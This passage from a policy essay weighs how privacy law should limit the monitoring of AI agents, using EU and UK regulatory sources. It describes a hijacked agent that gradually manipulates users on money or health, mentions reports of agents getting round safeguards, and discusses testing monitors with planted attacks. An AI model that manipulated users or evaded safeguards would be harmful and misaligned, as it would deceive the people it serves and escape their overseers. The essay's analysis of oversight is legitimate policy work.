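Security teams have a serious objection to any necessity test. They would have to show why they need data before collecting it, but the most dangerous attack may be one that nobody has thought of. Gardhouse and colleagues imagine a hijacked agent that advises people on money or health. Each answer seems helpful, but over many exchanges the agent steers the user by what it emphasises. A narrow filter for that would be very hard to write in advance.

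Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to its chapter on safety and security, information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten before the developer learns of the incident. The Code treats this as a reason to record relevant information beforehand.

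A necessity test can allow for unknown threats by permitting broad collection for a limited time. The overseer would name a class of harm, such as slow manipulation by a hijacked agent, and explain how stored content could reveal it. It could then keep the content for 90 days at a time, and permission would lapse unless a review renewed it. The overseer would not have to prove that a particular attack is coming, but a hunch that the data might be useful one day would not be enough.

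The reviews would be difficult because new kinds of attack may be rare. If one appears every two years on average, a 90-day period has only about a 12% chance of containing one. Most reviews would therefore find that no attacks had been caught using the stored content, even if storing it was wise. To learn more, the overseer could ask people outside the monitoring team to invent attacks and stage them during the period. One group of investigators would look for them with the stored content and another without it. If both groups did equally well, the permission should lapse.

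Time limits also fail if renewal becomes a formality. The overseer should have to give a fresh reason for each renewal, and someone who doesn't work for the overseer should decide whether to grant it. Under those conditions, the possibility of unknown threats justifies temporary collection for powerful agents. It is a much weaker justification for an agent that can only draft replies.

### When one miss could be a catastrophe

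Another objection is that a single missed catastrophe would outweigh a vast number of small intrusions. As an invented example, suppose broad monitoring covers 100 million people, each of whom would pay 10 cents a year to avoid it. The total burden is $10 million a year. If the monitoring reduces the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, its expected benefit is $100 million a year, ten times the burden. Even if each person would pay 50 cents, the benefit would be twice the burden.

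This is a good argument for monitoring, but it belongs in the balancing test. If a lighter monitor reduces the risk by the same amount and imposes a burden of only $2 million, the heavier one costs people an extra $8 million without reducing the risk any further.

A critic can still object that the standard depends on what counts as "the same amount." With $1 trillion at stake, the heavier monitor would justify its extra $8 million cost by reducing the yearly risk by a further eight in a million. No test could measure a difference that small, so a developer could always claim that the heavier monitor might be slightly better, and no monitor would ever fail the standard.

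The heavier monitor might also be very slightly worse. It may produce more false alarms and tire the people who check them, or create a store of data that criminals can steal and use in an attack. Without a concrete reason to expect either outcome, the possibility that it is worse cancels out the possibility that it is better. But if the heavier monitor reads a source that the lighter one ignores, and a plan for a biological attack could plausibly show up only there, the developer shouldn't have to wait for a measured difference before using it. For catastrophic harms, the law should accept a plausible mechanism as evidence. This exception should cover only the check that looks for the catastrophe, so a developer couldn't use the risk of a biological attack to justify keeping Tom's mail for product research.

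### Proving that two monitors are equal

To show that a lighter monitor works as well as a heavier one, a developer would ideally run both on the same traffic. Critics can fairly object that this test is itself intrusive, because the developer has to collect all the data that the lighter monitor was meant to avoid collecting.

Developers can avoid most of this by testing on invented conversations, staged incidents and traffic from volunteers. None of these fully matches real traffic, especially since people planning fraud are unlikely to volunteer. A developer also needs about 160 attacks per monitor to have an 80% chance of telling a monitor that catches 93% of attacks from one that catches 83%, at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 93% from 90% takes about 1,350 per monitor, which a large developer can script but a small firm can't.

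Tests can't prove exact equality, so a binding rule would have to set an acceptable margin before testing begins. European rules already accept similar comparisons elsewhere. Under the Code, a developer that departs from certain listed security measures must use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in a report to the AI Office. The Code also encourages developers to show that more efficient alternatives provide equal or better safety, but a more efficient monitor doesn't necessarily protect privacy.

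If tests on invented cases leave real doubt about whether a lighter monitor is adequate, a short trial on ordinary traffic may be defensible. The trial might involve a week of reading more than necessary, but it could spare people years of such monitoring, provided that the developer deletes the trial data and adopts the lighter monitor if it passes.

### Judging with hindsight

In *Quon*, the US Supreme Court worried that judges can nearly always imagine a less intrusive alternative after the fact. That worry applies strongly to stored data. By the time someone complains, the developer will know which few of its millions of trajectories mattered. The rest will look like needless collection, and an expert witness will easily describe a filter that would have kept only the relevant ones.

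After an attack, hindsight may also lead a court to find it obvious that the developer should have kept more data. A developer could then lose in court whether it kept more data or less, and might respond by collecting whatever its lawyers considered easiest to defend.

A fair rule would judge a developer's choice of monitoring method by the methods and evidence available at the time. The developer would keep a dated record of the options it considered, the tests it ran and its reasons for rejecting each lighter method. Mougán and colleagues explain that EU law already gives regulators comparable protection, allowing them some discretion when a decision needs a complex assessment of evidence that a court would be no better placed to repeat in hindsight. Developers deserve less discretion because, unlike regulators, they can profit from their own decisions.

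If a developer is judged by the methods available when it made its decision, "available" should include methods it could have found with reasonable effort, such as those its competitors had described publicly. Otherwise, the standard would reward developers for failing to look. Methods discovered later should count at the next review. If researchers publish a less intrusive monitor in March, that is no reason to condemn a decision made in January, but the developer would need a good reason to ignore it at a review in June.

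### What the test would still allow

Privacy advocates, by contrast, complain that a binding necessity test would forbid too little. The necessity step would let staff read every mailbox if that were the only way to catch a particular fraud. The overseer also chooses the aim, so a developer that set out to detect "every breach of our usage policies" could rule out any lighter monitor because it would miss some minor breach. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a January 2026 assessment of AI agents, notes the risk that organisations will set purposes broad enough to cover everything they might do.

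A formal test can also make mass scanning seem legitimate. Once a company passes it, public debate shifts from whether anyone should scan private messages to which scanner reads the least. Having a scanner in place also makes further intrusion easier. If software already reads every message for hijacking attempts, adding a search for copyright infringement or disloyal employees may require only a new instruction. Each addition looks small next to the existing scanning, so each might pass the test on its own, even if nobody would have accepted all of them together at the start.

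One remedy is to set limits that no benefit can override. The Irish regulator comes close to this on private messages. It calls training on them a "serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" that doesn't comply with the GDPR, however useful the training might be. It is less absolute about health data and other sensitive information, which companies may train on if they fully comply with data protection law.

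Absolute limits are risky for safety because they may eventually forbid something that would have saved lives. They should therefore apply to practices that contribute little to detection. Banning the use of monitoring data for advertising, or random browsing of conversations by staff, would reduce safety by almost nothing. A ban on all automated reading of private messages is a poor candidate because it would stop the scanner that protects Tom from a hijacked agent.

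Requiring narrow aims would solve many of the remaining problems. If the overseer has to state a harm, a deadline and a tolerated miss rate, and an outside reviewer has to approve them, an aim as broad as "every breach of our policies" will be rejected. The reviewer should also examine all the overseer's monitors together at least once a year, because reviewing one classifier at a time would not reveal that the overseer was running fifty.

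These measures don't fully answer the worry about legitimacy, because a reviewer who may only choose between scanners can't reject scanning altogether. A binding standard therefore has to include the balancing step and allow the reviewer to forbid monitoring for a particular aim, even when no less intrusive method exists.

### Who has to prove it

Most tests comparing two monitors will be inconclusive, so the outcome will often depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the heavier monitor catches 186 of 200 planted attacks and the lighter one catches 182. The gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The developer must then switch to the lighter monitor if it has to prove that the heavier one catches more, but can keep the heavier one if Tom has to prove that the lighter one is just as good.

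Tom can't prove anything, because he doesn't know the monitor exists and the developer has all the evidence. This is a strong reason to place the burden of proof on the overseer, as the GDPR does. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) describes a similar duty for the EU's own institutions, which must identify the risks their AI systems pose to people's rights, reduce them, and demonstrate how they did so. An institution that can't reduce the risks by reasonable means must find a different solution and consult the EDPS first.

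No developer can show that every conceivable alternative would fail. A fairer rule would require the developer to test a short list of standard alternatives: reading only metadata, reading only actions, deleting content after the check, and leaving storage with the customer. If a complainant then proposed another method, the developer would have to explain why it wouldn't have worked. A plausible mechanism should be enough to meet the burden for catastrophic harms, but the developer should have to run more tests for harms like a misdirected email, where more testing is possible.

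### Who should judge

Each of the possible judges has something that the others lack.

| Judge | What it knows best | What may distort its judgement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The monitor, the attacks, the false alarms | It pays for the monitor and profits from the model | It judges its own case |
| Customer | Its staff, clients and legal duties | It may be the wrongdoer | It can't see attacks on other customers |
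| Data protection authority | Privacy law and complaints | The public may blame it more for a privacy scandal than for a missed attack | It may have few engineers |
| Court | Both sides' evidence | Hindsight | It decides one case at a time, often years later |
| Independent auditor | Test results and how the system works | It may want the developer's business again | It can't settle what privacy is worth |

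Leaving everything to developers would be quick, and they know the threats, but Tom would have only the protection the developer chose to give him. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's reliance on industry standards and codes, with wide discretion for companies, could dilute the limits on agents. They also doubt that public authorities are ready to take over. Supervising agents takes technical expertise that governments struggle to afford, and the Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, which could delay action. They add that regulators check AI systems only intermittently, whereas an agent works continuously.

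The developer should probably make the first decision, because attacks could occur while it waited for a hearing. An auditor could then check the written comparison and run its own planted attacks throughout the year, since a single annual visit would miss a change made the following week. To keep the auditor independent, the authority could appoint it and charge the developer for the work. The authority would set the absolute limits, approve the aims and hear complaints from people who have no contract with anyone involved. It should consult a body responsible for AI safety before it restricts a monitor that detects serious attacks, because a privacy regulator may not see what the monitor prevents. Courts would still hear appeals.

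Customers can decide what happens to content in their own accounts, but they can't speak for everyone whose data that content includes. Nadia's firm might prefer a monitor that protects its secrets from the developer but lets every manager read Tom's messages.

### What regulators have asked for

In 2025 and 2026, regulators have applied existing privacy rules to agents, but they have concentrated on what agents may do with data and said much less about how companies may monitor agents. The ICO's January report says that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do. It says they shouldn't give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", and must carry out an impact assessment before any use likely to put people's information at high risk. The same reasoning should apply to what a monitor stores. The ICO also doubts whether organisations can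 effectively monitor a growing number of agents, and suggests that they may need other agents to supervise them. The supervising agents would also read personal data, so they would need their own justification.

The ICO held a call for evidence on agents from October 8 to November 20, 2026. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, warned companies that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". Heaton reports that the ICO had also contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, explains that the call creates no binding rules, but its results will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces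 the law.

Several of the ICO's 30 requests concern keeping more records, including tamper-evident logs that identify the agent behind each action and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. A privacy regulator has good reasons to ask about them, because Tom can't exercise his rights if nobody can tell whether an agent used his messages. But a log organised by whose data the agent used would also be a list of third parties and their dealings with the firm. The ICO will have to specify how much such a log should contain, or companies may create new files on people in order to protect their rights.

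The Irish regulator has gone further in getting commitments, though so far these concern training. It expects more cases involving agents, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). The Spanish authority's "no log" recommendation, discussed earlier, is closer to a rule on monitoring, but it is guidance for organisations that use agents.

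Developers of the most capable models who sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to monitor those models after release and to take eleven example methods into account. One is "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis" of the model's inputs and outputs, and another is monitoring hidden chains of thought. Taking an example into account is a much weaker duty than choosing the least intrusive method that works, and the Code doesn't rank the examples by intrusion. The Code's principle of proportionality, like the one Mougán and colleagues discuss, matches the developer's effort to the risk.

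The Code sets stricter rules for outsiders who test the models than for developers. Independent evaluators who come across sensitive user data lose their protection against retaliation unless they "collect only what is necessary", do not spread the data, and delete it as soon as the law allows. There is no obvious reason to hold developers to a lower standard when they read user data every day.

Developers who sign the Code must still comply with the GDPR, but the Code affects what the AI Office looks for. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for companies that follow the Code will focus on whether they keep to it. A developer could therefore satisfy the AI Office with a monitor that a data protection authority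 would reject.

A small amendment would narrow that gap. Developers who sign already have to report to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and to reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months. The same report could list the lighter monitors the developer tested, how much each caught, and why the developer chose a heavier one.
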